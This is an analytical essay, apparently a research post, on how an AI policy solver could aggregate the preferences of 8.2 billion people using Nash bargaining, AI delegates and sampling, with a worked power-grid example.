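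The drawback is that the formula can't reflect need. Suppose a power cut would spoil Ana's dinner and endanger Ben's mother. If each loss is equally large relative to the other outcomes that person could face, the formula treats the two losses alike. Many people would think a fair rule has to take the difference into account.

Other rules do compare people's utilities. Kim and colleagues arrange the common rules along a scale set by one number, p. At p = 1 the rule is the average utility, and at minus infinity it is the utility of whoever is worst off. At p = 0 it is the nth root of the product of all n people's utilities, which is Nash's rule with baselines of zero. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) points out that the average and the minimum are equal when there is only one party. The choice between rules therefore arises only when there are several.

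Kim and colleagues warn that a small change in p can produce a very different policy. But in their test on distributing disaster aid, at least one of four policies, chosen from 10,000 candidates, scored within 0.2 per cent of the best available at every value of p they checked. A public body could therefore show people a short menu of policies instead of asking them to agree on a theory of fairness first.

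### Three districts

Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo live in three different districts. Policy A spares Ana's district from all cuts, B spares Ben's, and C spares Cleo's. Each person values their favourite at 1 and the other two at 0. Under a compromise, M, the cuts rotate among the districts. Cleo gets slightly less from M because her district has older lines.

| | Ana | Ben | Cleo |
|---|---|---|---|
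| Policy A | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Policy B | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Policy C | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Compromise M | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Baseline: random dictator | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Gain from M | 0.267 | 0.267 | 0.167 |

Under Dalrymple's random dictator baseline, each person has a one-in-three chance of choosing for everyone, which is worth 1/3 to each. M gives all three more than that, and the product of their gains is about 0.012. A, B and C each leave two people with nothing, so none is acceptable alone.

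A quick test shows whether a lottery could do better than M. It gives each person a weight equal to one divided by their gain (3.75 for Ana and Ben, 6 for Cleo), then adds up the weighted utilities of each policy. M scores 7.5, C scores 6, and A and B score 3.75 each. Since no policy scores higher than M, no lottery can improve on it, and M is the Nash solution. The same test works for any number of people.

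Lotteries matter more if M is worse for Cleo. If M gave her only 0.3, she would be below her baseline and could reject it. The Nash solution would then be a lottery with an 82 per cent chance of M and an 18 per cent chance of C. On average, Ana and Ben would get 0.49 each and Cleo 0.43, so all three would again do better than their baselines.

Without M, the method would fail. Any lottery over A, B and C gives the three people utilities that add up to 1, so they can't all get more than 1/3. The only lottery that leaves nobody below the baseline is the baseline itself, where the product is zero. *Fairness-Aware Performance Evaluation for Multi-Party Multi-Objective Optimization* (2026) states the minimum requirement that at least one achievable outcome leaves every party at or above the baseline. Gupta and colleagues make the stricter assumption that some outcome is better than the baseline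 for everyone. Extreme preferences can make this assumption hard to satisfy.

*Procedural Fairness in Multi-Agent Bandits* (2026) guarantees an answer by instead multiplying the probabilities that a lottery gives to each party's favourite options. That product can always be positive, because an equal-chance lottery over the favourites gives everyone a share. But M is nobody's favourite, so this rule would give it no chance and return the one-in-three lottery, although all three people prefer M.

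Some economists also reject the condition about striking out options. In 1975 Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed a rule without it, which gives everyone the same fraction of what they would gain from their favourite option. That rule would pick M ten times in eleven and C once in eleven, giving all three people 0.545. Ana and Ben would each give up about 0.05 so that Cleo could have the same share as them. Gupta and colleagues say that no condition in this field is universally accepted. I expect many people would find equal shares easier to understand than a product.

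*Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) found that neither rule is consistent with its condition for rational group preferences. Nash's formula also ranked Ana and Ben's lottery above both of its possible results, which a single person who maximises expected utility would never do. After an unlucky draw, the parties may therefore want to bargain again, and the agreement holds only if something stops them.

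### Changing the baseline

The other obvious baseline is the status quo, meaning how each person's life would go without the AI. If the status quo gave Ana, Ben and Cleo 0.1 each, M would still be the Nash solution, but an unequal status quo would change the answer.

Suppose Ana's district already has priority, so the status quo gives her 0.6 and the others 0.1 each. M now gives Ana no gain, so its product is zero. The Nash solution becomes a lottery with a 27 per cent chance of A and a 73 per cent chance of M. Ana gets 0.71 on average, Ben 0.44 and Cleo 0.36. All three do better than under the status quo, but Ben and Cleo do much worse than the 0.6 and 0.5 they would get from the random dictator baseline.

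People with advantages have a reason to prefer the status quo baseline, and people without them have a reason to prefer the random dictator lottery. Computing power hardly affects the choice. For a fixed list of policies, the solver can compute the random dictator baseline by counting how many people rank each policy first, then averaging each person's utilities, weighted by those counts. A status quo baseline needs one more forecast for each person.

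### Eight billion rows

With 1,000 verified policies and 8.2 billion people, the solver needs 8.2 trillion utilities. At four bytes each, they take up about 33 terabytes, which a few large disks can hold.

Computers can't multiply the gains directly. If everyone's gain were 0.5, the product would be a decimal point followed by about 2.5 billion zeros. The solver can add the logarithms of the gains instead, because the lottery with the largest product also has the largest sum of logarithms:

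ln(u₁ − d₁) + ln(u₂ − d₂) + … + ln(uₙ − dₙ)

This sum is a concave function of the lottery's probabilities, so any local maximum is also the overall maximum, and a solver that keeps increasing the sum will approach the best answer. The solver has to find 1,000 probabilities, one for each policy, however many people take part.

The solver starts from a lottery that leaves everyone above the baseline. It weights each person's utility by one divided by their current gain, adds up the weighted utilities for each policy, and shifts some probability towards the policies with the highest totals. It repeats this until no policy scores higher than the current lottery, which is the same test that identified M.

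Each round takes about 8.2 trillion multiplications and as many additions. A modern graphics processor can do that in about a second, and a hundred fast disks could supply the data in about two minutes. Several hundred rounds would take less than a day. Anyone with access to everyone's utilities could check the result in a single pass, although many people would want their own utilities kept private.

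The weights create a numerical difficulty because a person whose gain is one millionth counts a million times as much as a person whose gain is 1. Small errors in the gains of people close to their baselines can therefore change the whole result.

### Where would the policies come from?

Producing the 1,000 policies takes the most computation. Multi-objective reinforcement learning, one of the methods Dalrymple suggested in the 2024 call, trains an AI system by trial and error on several goals, with a separate score for each. Researchers have mostly used it with very few goals. Park and Sung (2025) report in *Reward Dimension Reduction for Scalable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* that most test environments have two to four.

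Two papers from 2026 consider similar numbers of objectives. *Pareto-Conditioned Diffusion Models for Offline Multi-Objective Optimization* tested its method on artificial problems with three to six objectives and found consistent improvements. *MO-Playground* reports that one robotics method needed five days on a single graphics card to map the trade-offs between seven objectives. Another method needs thousands of separate neural networks for three or more objectives.

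Most of the computation goes into preparing for every possible trade-off. Siddique, Li and Cao (2026), in *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, say that finding all the Pareto-optimal policies is impractical in large problems because the set grows exponentially. Evolutionary methods, which improve a population of candidate solutions, also get worse as objectives multiply, according to *Quality-Diversity Optimization as Multi-Objective Optimization* (2026). Michailidis, Röpke and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Fairness Guarantees using Lorenz Dominance*, focus the search on policies that spread rewards more equally. Their method scaled better on transport planning for Xi'an and Amsterdam.

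Park and Sung handled sixteen objectives by compressing them. They tested this on a road junction with sixteen incoming lanes, each with its own score for waiting time. The system learned to combine the sixteen scores into four weighted averages and trained on those. It scored about 38 times as high as the same algorithm without compression on a standard measure of how much of the range of trade-offs a set of policies covers. Because every weight is positive, a policy that is optimal for some weighting of the four averages is also Pareto-optimal for the sixteen lanes.

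The same method could combine eight billion people into a few thousand groups, but individuals would no longer be represented directly. Although the result could still be Pareto-optimal, a gain for Ana could offset a loss for Ben if both were in the same weighted average.

A Nash bargain requires only one point on the frontier. The solver could start with a few verified policies, find the best lottery over them and calculate each person's weight. A training run would then search for a new policy that maximises the weighted sum of everyone's utilities. If the new policy scored higher than the current lottery and passed the verifier, it would join the list, and the solver would run again. Each training run has a single combined goal, however many people contribute to it. This fits the 2022 design, in which a learning system searches for policies under various weightings.

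Kim and colleagues give some reason to think that the number of parties is manageable. Their bound on the number of optimisation runs needed to cover all their fairness rules grows with the logarithm of the logarithm of the number of parties, which is about 0.9 for twelve parties and 3.1 for 8.2 billion. The bound rises faster with the ratio between the largest and smallest rewards, which could be enormous across all of humanity. Each run may also take a great deal of computation, which the bound doesn't include.

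Their largest experiment used data on 2,100 people in an Indian programme that sends health information to mothers by phone. But the parties in the calculation were 200 reward functions, each favouring different social groups, rather than the 2,100 people. The system chose among policies that the researchers had trained beforehand, so the experiment supports the idea of choosing from a finished list. It is weak evidence that anyone could produce a good list for billions of separate parties.

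Training also isn't guaranteed to find the best policy. If nobody discovers M, the solver can't choose it, and Ana, Ben and Cleo are left with the lottery. Better policies can make the bargain easier for everyone. In a simple model in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, two parties split a single good and get half each. When they discover that they care about entirely different aspects of it, each can have everything they want, which doubles both payoffs. Siddique and colleagues show that policies that keep track of past rewards can be fairer than those that don't. For example, a grid controller that records whose power went off last week can give those people priority this week.

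Every policy on the list must also pass the verifier. In the comments under *A list of core AI safety problems*, a reader doubted that model checking, which tests a policy against the possible states of a model, could handle a model of the real world. Dalrymple agreed that existing methods would probably not scale well and wanted powerful AI to help search for proofs. He argued that the resulting limits on risk would still be sound, though perhaps too loose to justify using the policy. In that case, the solver would have few or no policies to choose from. By late 2025 he thought AI was improving faster than he had expected, so finding proofs may now be less of an obstacle than building a good enough world model.

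### Predicting 8.2 trillion effects

Each entry in the table is a prediction about one person's life under one policy. In the Indian health programme, the model tracked over twelve weeks whether each person listened to a weekly message for more than thirty seconds. A policy that ran a national grid for a year would affect heating, jobs, prices and health, and a plan for the whole world would affect nearly everything.

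Prediction errors matter more in a bargain than in an average. Suppose everybody is in Cleo's position, with a true gain of 0.167, and the predicted gains have random errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. The predictions would wrongly put about 5 per cent of people, or about 390 million, below their baselines. These errors would mostly cancel out in a survey of average welfare, but in the Nash calculation a single negative gain is enough to exclude a policy. A cautious forecaster who used the worst plausible figure for each person would exclude even more good policies.

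Giving everyone a seat therefore requires either very accurate predictions or some tolerance for apparent losses. That tolerance weakens the protection, because the solver can't distinguish a real loss to Ben from a prediction error.

### People who disagree about the facts

This section has so far assumed that everyone accepts the same predictions, but under Dalrymple's 2023 list, people could have different models of the world as well as different specifications. Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, worked out how differing models affect a Pareto-optimal policy.

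In their example, a robot will divide a cake between Alice and Bob. To each of them, half the cake is worth 20 and the whole cake is worth 30. Alice is 90 per cent sure that the cake is red, and Bob is 90 per cent sure that it is green. Neither cares about the colour. An even split gives them 20 each. But if the robot gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each of them expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer this bet to the even split.

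No robot that maximises a fixed weighted sum of their utilities can match this. Critch and Russell proved that a robot following a Pareto-optimal policy must evaluate each party's prospects using that party's own beliefs, and must multiply each party's weight by the probability that party gave to what actually happens. If Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the cake is red, Alice's weight becomes nine times Bob's, and she gets all of the cake. The result holds for any number of parties. Nash's formula would set each person's starting weight, again as one divided by their expected gain.

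Small differences in forecasting ability can compound quickly. Suppose that every day for a month, Ana gives a probability of 60 per cent to what then happens on the grid, and Ben gives 50 per cent. Ana's weight relative to Ben's grows by a fifth each day, so after thirty days it is about 237 times its starting value. Even if they began with equal seats, Ana could end up with almost all the influence, under terms both had accepted.

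Accepting such terms may be a mistake. Whatever the true chance of a red cake, at least one of Alice and Bob would do better on average with the even split. An observer who thinks the two colours equally likely would value the bet at 15 for each of them and sharing at 20. Dalrymple wanted proposals to be good for citizens both in their own judgement and from a depersonalised well-being perspective, and the bet is good only in their own judgement.

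Billions of people also wouldn't meet the theorem's conditions. Critch and Russell assume that the parties know one another's beliefs and have already updated their own in response. They had in mind groups such as families, companies and nations that might share one AI system instead of building rival ones. They also note that the parties must remain willing to honour the contract after the bets have paid out, which would be hard for Bob if Alice had won the cake.

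Using one shared world model would remove the bets and keep the weights fixed, as in an older theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. It would also require fewer simulations. Evaluating 1,000 policies would take 1,000 sets of simulations with a shared model, but could take 8.2 trillion with a separate model for each person. But people who reject the shared model may not believe that the deal benefits them. A compromise would be to let people choose among perhaps fifty published models and guarantee a minimum standard of living to those whose model predicts badly. The guarantee would rule out some bets that both sides wanted, but it would prevent a bad forecast from leaving anyone without basic needs such as heating.

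### Bargaining without utilities

Changing the units of a person's utilities doesn't affect the Nash solution, but some other distortions can. In an example from Gupta and colleagues, two people choose a number between 0 and 1, which could be the share of power cuts that happen at night. The first wants 0 and the second wants 1, and each person's loss of utility is the square of the distance from their favourite. The Nash solution is 0.5. Squaring the first person's losses again doesn't change how that person ranks the options, but it moves the solution to about 0.6, closer to the second person's favourite.

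Such distortions can arise when people exaggerate, or when software estimates utilities from choices between pairs of options. Gupta and colleagues therefore propose a method that needs no utilities. A mediator asks each party only to compare pairs of options, and uses the answers to find the direction in which that party would most like to move the current proposal. The mediator then moves the proposal in a combination of these directions, giving more weight to parties who are further from their favourite outcome. In the two-person example, the proposal settles on 0.5 whether or not the costs are distorted.

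The researchers tested the new method with ten simulated agents arranging themselves on a plane. When they distorted the costs of half the agents, the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions shifted heavily in favour of that half, while the new method stayed balanced. The work in each round grows only in proportion to the number of parties, but in a second experiment the mediator asked each of ten investors up to 10,000 questions per round. At that rate, eight billion people would need AI delegates to answer for them.

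The method also has no baseline to protect Ben, so it can settle on an outcome that leaves him worse off than no agreement. When the choice is a single number, the method returns the average of everyone's favourites, so a person can still pull the result their way by naming a more extreme favourite. The method also depends on distances between proposals, which are easy to define for a share of night cuts but not for two neural networks that run a grid.

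Rankings offer another way to do without utilities. In *Policy Aggregation*, Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024) represent each policy as a point that records how often it takes each action in each situation. All the possible policies form a solid shape with many dimensions. A person's opinion of a policy can then be expressed as a volume, such as the share of the shape containing policies that the person likes less. If Ben prefers a policy to 80 per cent of the alternatives and Ana prefers it to 60 per cent, the two figures can be compared without measuring how strongly either of them feels.

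Dong and colleagues use the same kind of volume to extend their veto rule from lists to continuous ranges of options. Under the extended rule, one person in 8.2 billion can alone block the options they rank in the worst 8.2-billionth of the range, provided they also find those options unacceptable. Unlike the Nash method, this veto needs no baseline and uses only each person's ranking of the options and which ones they accept. But it would protect Ben from cuts to his district only if he ranked that policy below almost every other conceivable way of running the grid.

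## How could everyone's preferences be collected?

Suppose an AI system interviewed each of the world's 8.2 billion people, and each interview took 10,000 tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. At an illustrative price of $1 per million tokens, the total of 82 trillion tokens would cost $82 million, or one cent a person. The actual cost could be much higher, because a model may reread the conversation before each reply and better models cost more per token. Even with five times as many tokens at twenty times the price, the interviews would cost $8.2 billion, or one dollar a person.

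People's time is worth far more than that. Half an hour each adds up to 4.1 billion hours, and half an hour is probably too short. *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024) used two-hour interviews to create AI imitations of real individuals. According to *Synthetic Personalities* (2026), the transcripts ran to about 6,500 words each, a little under 10,000 tokens. Two hours each adds up to 16.4 billion hours. Even at $2 an hour, that time is worth $33 billion, 400 times the $82 million.

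### Reaching people

ITU (2026), the United Nations agency for digital technologies, estimates that 6.3 billion people use the internet and 2 billion don't. In high-income countries 93 per cent of people are online, compared with 32 per cent in low-income countries. The solver's table has no row for anyone the interviewer misses, so a policy could harm them and still pass the Pareto test.

Most people who are offline live within range of a signal. Networks of 3G or better cover 97 per cent of the world's population, leaving roughly 250 million people out of range. Offline people within range may lack a device, the skills to use it or the money to get online. In the least developed countries, the median mobile data plan costs 6.1 per cent of national income per head. Collecting preferences by ordinary phone call would help, since 57 per cent of people aged ten and over in low-income countries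 own a mobile phone.

Field workers could visit the rest. One worker carrying a phone might manage ten half-hour interviews a day, or 2,500 a year, so 800,000 workers could reach 2 billion people in a year. At $5,000 each, their wages would total $4 billion, about fifty times the illustrative token bill for all of humanity. Large censuses already use workforces of roughly this size, but they depend on governments letting the workers in.

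An organiser would have to check identities, because otherwise one person could register many times and software could add millions of invented people. But requiring official documents would shut out many of the people who are already hardest to reach. In the World Bank presentation *Making Digital Credentials Work for Everyone*, Eichholtzer (2026) reports that about 800 million people have no ID and more than 2.8 billion lack access to one that works online.

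More than half of the people without an ID are children whose births nobody registered, according to the World Bank's *ID4D Global Dataset*. Adults without an ID in low-income countries most often blamed the required documents, the distance to a registration point, or the cost. At least 60 countries have alternative procedures for people without the usual papers, and a worldwide consultation would need something similar.

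The interviewer also has to understand the answers. In *Artificial intelligence is creating a new global linguistic hierarchy* (2026), Occhini, Tanaka-Ishii and colleagues counted the models for 6,003 languages on Hugging Face, the main site where developers share them, and found none for 2,171. Chittagonian, with about 13 million speakers, had one. Breton, with about 200,000 speakers, had as many as Igbo, with about 31 million. These figures show where developers have put their effort, but they are weak evidence of quality. A large commercial model may cope with a language that has no model of its own.

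*Invisible Languages of the LLM Universe* (Khanna and Li, 2025) compared how widely people use each language with how often it appears online. Of the 7,613 living languages, about 2,000 scored above the median for use but below the median for online presence. Because the cut-offs are medians, many of these languages may be fairly small. But Javanese, which has more than 69 million speakers, also has little presence on the sites that supply training data.

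Tests of translation quality show a similar gap. *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026) measured how well texts survive translation through a series of languages. The best model, Gemini-3-Flash, scored 93.0 out of 100 on languages with plenty of training data and 79.4 on those with little. The next-best model scored 64.4 on the second group. An interviewer that misses the word "not" would record a refusal as consent. Newer models probably make fewer such errors, but the errors fall mainly on people who speak languages with little training data.

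Spoken interviews would let people take part without reading or writing. *Omnilingual ASR* (2025) offers open-source speech recognition for more than 1,600 languages, but the interviewing model must also understand the transcript. *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (2026), which tests what models know about teaching children to read, found that the models strongest in Kiswahili were the largest and most expensive. Cheap models that can run offline did worst. The people hardest to reach would therefore need the most expensive models, and $1 per million tokens is probably too low a price to assume for interviewing them.

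### People who can't speak for themselves

Roughly a quarter of humanity is under fifteen. Parents are the obvious choice to speak for small children, but if they repeated their own preferences, a couple with six children would hold eight seats and a childless couple two. In Nash's product of gains, the larger family's wishes would then count four times as much as the childless couple's.

The organiser could instead ask parents only about the child's interests, such as health, schooling and safety. That would reduce the duplication, though parents would still decide what counts as good schooling. Older children can answer some questions themselves; a ten-year-old, for example, can say whether she minds doing homework in the dark.

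Some adults can't express a preference either, for example because of advanced dementia. Their earlier statements are probably the best guide. If there are none, a relative or guardian could answer for them, as they do for medical decisions. If Ben's mother could no longer speak, Ben would know her needs better than anyone else, but he would then hold her seat as well as his own. To avoid this, an independent doctor could answer for her by applying Dalrymple's well-being test.

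People under coercion may not dare to say what they really want. Low phone ownership makes this worse, since many people would have to answer on a phone that belongs to a husband, a parent or an employer. Field workers could offer private interviews, and the organiser could let people change their answers later and count only the last ones. Neither measure helps much where a government punishes a whole village for answers it dislikes.

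Secrecy also conflicts with checking. Ben may want proof that the solver used the utilities he gave. But if he can show that proof to anyone else, his employer can make him show it.

Nobody can interview future generations, and the Pareto test doesn't fit them well. A thirty-year policy changes where people live, whom they meet and when they have children, so many of the people who would exist under the policy would never exist under the baseline. For those people, there is no baseline outcome to compare with when judging whether the policy makes them worse off.

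Trustees could hold seats for future people, but it is hard to say how many seats they should hold. If every possible future person had a seat, together they could outweigh everyone alive, while a single seat for all of them among 8.2 billion would give them almost no influence. A fixed rule in the safety specification seems more practical, such as the floor on living standards that davidad suggested for people in general.

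### From a conversation to a number

Most people can answer questions, but their answers have to be turned into utilities before the solver can use them. davidad wanted to obtain these utilities mainly through "linguistic dialogues" rather than by watching what people do. This choice makes sense because an observer can't tell from behaviour alone whether a person is pursuing what she wants or systematically working against it. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* recounts a 2018 result by Armstrong and Mindermann, who showed that the same behaviour can fit opposite preferences.

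Suppose Ben tells an elicitor that he can live with power cuts as long as his mother's ventilator keeps running. The elicitor has to find both the power cuts and the ventilator in the world model. The model probably covers how many hours Ben's address goes without power, but it may not cover the ventilator or its battery. If it doesn't, somebody would have to add them before the bargain could take Ben's main concern into account.

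The elicitor next drafts a formal condition. For example, the probability of a cut that outlasts the four-hour battery must stay below one in 100,000 a year. The elicitor then searches the draft for loopholes and revises it until Ben stops objecting.

The elicitor can get utilities as well as limits by offering Ben gambles, a standard method from economics. Ben's favourite policy cuts Ana's district at night, and his least favourite cuts his own district first. The elicitor assigns these utilities of 6 and 1, then asks whether he would rather have rotating cuts for certain or a gamble between the two policies, and adjusts the odds until he finds both options equally good. If he does so when the gamble gives him an 80 per cent chance of his favourite, rotation is worth 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 1 = 5. The same method sets his baseline at 2 if he finds having no agreement as good as a gamble with a 20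 per cent chance of his favourite.

His answer may depend on the wording. An 80 per cent chance of getting his favourite can also be described as a 20 per cent risk of losing power first, and the second description could make him more cautious. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* lists such framing effects among the systematic ways people depart from the standard theory of choice. People also misjudge very high and very low probabilities, which is a problem for a method that uses probabilities to measure utility.

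Errors like these can change the bargain. If Ben were indifferent at 40 per cent instead of 80, rotation would be worth only 3 to him. The product of the gains from rotation would fall from 9 to 3, below the 4 for the night cuts, so a solver that had to pick a single policy would choose the night cuts. The choice switches once his answer drops below about 47 per cent.

Ben has lived through power cuts, but few people have a settled view of a plan to end the period of acute risk from AI, so the interview would partly create the preference it was meant to record. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* argues that people construct preferences from their reasons and values, and that they may be unable to rank some options. One remedy is to record a range. But if Ben's range for rotation runs from 3 to 5, the solver could select either policy on the basis of that range.

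Answering likely objections, davidad accepted that people's informal judgements are "buggy and inconsistent". He saw this as a reason to write wishes down formally, much as laws turned vague disapproval into clear limits. He also thought people could learn to check long formal documents, since each of the several billion lines in Google's codebase had been reviewed by at least three people.

Google's reviewers are programmers, though, whereas Ben would need software to translate the formula back into words. Amster and colleagues' version of that check was correct no more than 93 per cent of the time. If every person had one specification, it would misjudge more than 500 million specifications. davidad warned that a language model's account of the formula can't replace understanding it, because such accounts are often untrue.

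Time is another limit. A person could answer perhaps thirty questions of this kind in half an hour, but a solver choosing among 1,000 policies needs 1,000 utilities from each person, so software would have to predict almost all of them.

### How well can AI delegates predict people?

In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, researchers interviewed 1,052 Americans and gave the transcripts to a language model, which then tried to answer a long-running national survey as each person would. The model matched people's answers 85 per cent as accurately as the people matched their own answers two weeks later. If someone repeats 80 per cent of her answers, the model would get about 68 per cent right.

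*Synthetic Personalities* gives revised figures for this score: 0.83 for agents that had only the two-hour interview, and 0.74 for agents that knew only demographic facts, such as age and sex. On economic games, in which people make decisions about money, the score was 0.66. This lower figure is more relevant because those games are closer to bargaining than a survey is. In *Simulating Human Behavior with AI Agents*, a Stanford HAI policy brief, the researchers write that current designs "must cover some distance before their use is reliable".

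Later tests used more questions that the software had not seen. *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026) used more than 2,000 people's answers to 500 questions to predict their answers to 88 others. GPT-5.4-nano, a small OpenAI model, predicted the exact answer about 57 per cent of the time from the full record and about 62 per cent from a better summary of each person. At the higher rate, delegates for everyone would give about 3.1 billion wrong answers to each question, although some would be close to the right one.

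*Generating Public Health Responses using Survey-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) describes two results that seem to conflict. In one study, AI versions of people got 72 per cent of unseen questions right, which was 88 per cent of the rate at which people answered consistently themselves. In another, covering 164 outcomes in 19 preregistered studies, the average correlation between AI and human answers was only about 0.2.

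Software can predict most people's answers correctly and still be poor at telling people apart. Suppose eight in ten people on the grid prefer rotation. A delegate that answers "rotation" for everybody is right 80 per cent of the time, but its answers don't show who the other two are. Correlation measures how well the software distinguishes between people, and a correlation of 0.2 accounts for only about 4 per cent of the differences between them.

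Other studies support this explanation. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) tested predictions of personality and found that many models' predictions stayed close to the population average, so their low average errors were poor evidence that they had captured individual differences. *Mitigating identity essentialism in LLM agents with longitudinal life trajectories* (2026) found that agents built from fixed profiles exaggerate differences between demographic groups and understate variety within them.

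*From Demographics to Survey Anchors* (2026) compared agents built from seven demographic facts about a person with agents that also had about 175 of that person's survey answers. The extra answers brought the spread of responses 29 per cent closer to the human spread, but the agents' answers still leaned towards the middle. The paper warns that agents built from demographics alone could lead policymakers to overestimate consensus.

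This kind of error is particularly damaging in a bargain. Ben has his own seat so that the solver can take into account how he differs from his neighbours. If his delegate reports the regional average, Ana's preferences in effect count twice and the ventilator is missing from every row.

Evidence from outside the West is thinner and less encouraging. In *Simulating human well-being with large language models*, Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues (2025) gave four leading models written profiles of 64,000 people in 64 countries and asked them to predict each person's well-being. The models did worse than ordinary statistical methods, though those methods had the advantage of learning from people's actual well-being scores. The models' errors were largest in countries that their training data underrepresents, and extra context reduced these errors but didn't remove them. The researchers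 still concluded that the models should not replace people's own reports.

That study was about well-being rather than choices between policies. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) cites work on values in which models captured the world's moral diversity poorly and stereotyped cultures in predictable ways. A delegate trained mostly on English text might therefore serve Ben fairly well and a Chittagonian speaker badly, but the solver would treat both rows as equally reliable.

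In *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) tested delegates in a real procedure for reaching agreement. Groups of three to five people in the UK wrote down their opinions on a political question. A language model called the Habermas Machine drafted a consensus statement, each person criticised the draft, and the model revised it. Participants in the original experiments preferred the model's statements to those written by human mediators.

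Jarrett and colleagues trained models to write the criticisms, using data from 1,828 people. They then tested the models on 462 other people and on new questions. Each model acted as a person's delegate and could read that person's opinion before writing. In one example about a wealth tax, the person feared that rich people would leave the country. The larger delegate made the same point, while the smaller one simply agreed with the draft.

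The researchers argued that a good delegate does not have to copy a person's words as long as the group ends up with an equally acceptable result. The trained delegates did well by this standard, since estimated approval of the final statement fell little or not at all when they replaced one or all of the human critics.

However, another model produced those approval estimates, and the people represented never judged their delegates. The researchers also noticed that the mediator tended to disregard unusual criticisms. Replacing one critic makes little difference if that critic had little influence anyway, so if Ben's views were unusual, a delegate that left out his mother could pass this test. Jarrett and colleagues intended their delegates for simulating decisions and did not advocate replacing people with them.

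Stronger models have replaced most of those in these studies, and they will probably predict better from the same interview. But their predictions still can't account for a ventilator that nobody mentioned. It would be safer to use delegates to narrow 1,000 policies down to one, and then ask every person whether they prefer that policy to no agreement. At a minute each, this question would take about 137 million hours, one-thirtieth of the time for half-hour interviews. It would catch many of the delegates' worst mistakes if people answered honestly.

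### Would people tell the truth?

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* describes optimising people's combined preferences as "incentive incompatible", which means that people can sometimes do better by misreporting what they want. For example, if Ben claims that rotation is worth 3 to him instead of 5, the solver picks the night cuts, and he gains a point while Ana drops from 5 to 3. A badly worded question could have produced the same answer from Ben, so the solver can't use the number to distinguish lying from misunderstanding.

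Ana can respond by claiming that the night cuts would leave her below her baseline, which rules them out. If Ben makes the same claim about rotation, and the solver isn't allowed to use lotteries, no acceptable policy remains. Both then get 2, although each would have got 5 if both had been honest.

Such exaggeration has much less effect in a large population. Suppose half of the people want all power cuts at night and half want them all by day. Each person values their favourite at 1, the other arrangement at 0.5 and no agreement at 0, and the solver chooses what share of cuts to make at night. If everyone is honest, the Nash solution puts half the cuts at night. If there are only two people, one can get their favourite for every cut by falsely claiming to value the other arrangement at 0. The same lie among 8.2 billion people moves the share by about 3 divided by 8.2 billion, which nobody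 would notice.

This protection fails if many people lie in the same way. If everyone who prefers night cuts told the same lie, the solver would make every cut at night, just as it did for the single liar in a group of two. Billions of strangers would struggle to coordinate this, but AI delegates could make it easy. A company whose delegate served half the world could exaggerate for all its customers with one software update, and might advertise the result as better representation. If the other half's delegate also exaggerated, the share of cuts made at night would return to half. Public rules for delegates, with regular inspections, would be safer than relying on that balance.

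A false claim of loss, by contrast, can block a policy no matter how many others take part. People can also gain by lying when a policy treats them individually. If the grid operator compensates households according to the harm they report, Ben gains by overstating his harm, however many neighbours he has. The operator could check some claims against evidence, such as a prescription for a ventilator, but it has no similar way to check how much someone dislikes the dark.

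A person who can barely affect the result has little reason to lie, but also little reason to spend two hours thinking about power cuts. Paying everyone $5 to take part would cost $41 billion and wouldn't guarantee careful answers. People who skipped the interview would either lose their seats or have them filled by delegates based on little more than their age, sex and country.

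## Would a random sample of people do instead?

People would have more reason to think carefully about power cuts if fewer of them decided. An organiser could choose 1,000 people by lot, pay them, give each 80 hours with expert witnesses, and run the bargain on their utilities alone. That would take 80,000 hours of people's time, compared with 4.1 billion for half-hour interviews with everyone. Whether it would still protect people outside the sample depends on the rule the solver applies.

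### Averages and vetoes

Some rules need only an average. Suppose everyone rates a policy between 0 and 1, and the organiser wants to know humanity's average rating to within 0.01, with 95 per cent confidence. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability theory, gives a number of people that is always enough:

n = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

Here ε is the permitted error, 0.01, and δ is the permitted chance of a larger error, 0.05. With these values, the formula gives a sample of about 18,400 people. The size of the population doesn't appear in the formula, so the same number is enough for a city or the whole world. Estimating the averages for 1,000 policies at once takes about 53,000 people, because each extra policy adds another chance of a misleading result. Storing the utilities of those 53,000 people would take about 0.2 gigabytes, compared with 33 terabytes for everyone's.

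Vetoes are much harder to sample. Suppose a policy leaves ten of the ten million people on a grid below the baseline. They might all depend on ventilators at home, as Ben's mother does. A random sample of 1,000 has about a 0.1 per cent chance of including any of them. The organiser would have to interview about 2.6 million people to have a 95 per cent chance of finding even one, and nearly everybody to have the same chance of finding all ten.

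If nobody in a sample of 1,000 reports a loss, the organiser can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about 0.3 per cent of people lose, but that could still be almost 25 million people worldwide.

Nash's rule falls between these cases. The solver can average the logarithms of people's gains instead of summing them, as *An Axiomatic Theory of Provably-Fair Welfare-Centric Machine Learning* (2021) does for baselines of zero. If every gain lies between 0.01 and 1, a sample of about 390,000 people is enough to estimate that average to within 0.01. But the logarithm falls without limit as a gain approaches zero. If one person in a million gains nothing, the product of everyone's gains is zero, but a sample that misses those people can make the policy look excellent.

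| Rule | What the solver needs to know | Does a random sample work? |
|---|---|---|
| Highest average utility | An average | Yes |
| Random dictator baseline | How many people rank each policy first | Yes |
| Dong and colleagues' group veto | How large each objecting group is | Yes, unless a group is close to the threshold |
| Nash product, if everyone is sure of some minimum gain | An average of logarithms | Yes, with a larger sample |
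| Nash product without that minimum | The same average, and who gains almost nothing | Not reliably |
| Best result for the worst-off person | The lowest utility | No |
| Pareto test | Whether anyone at all loses | No |
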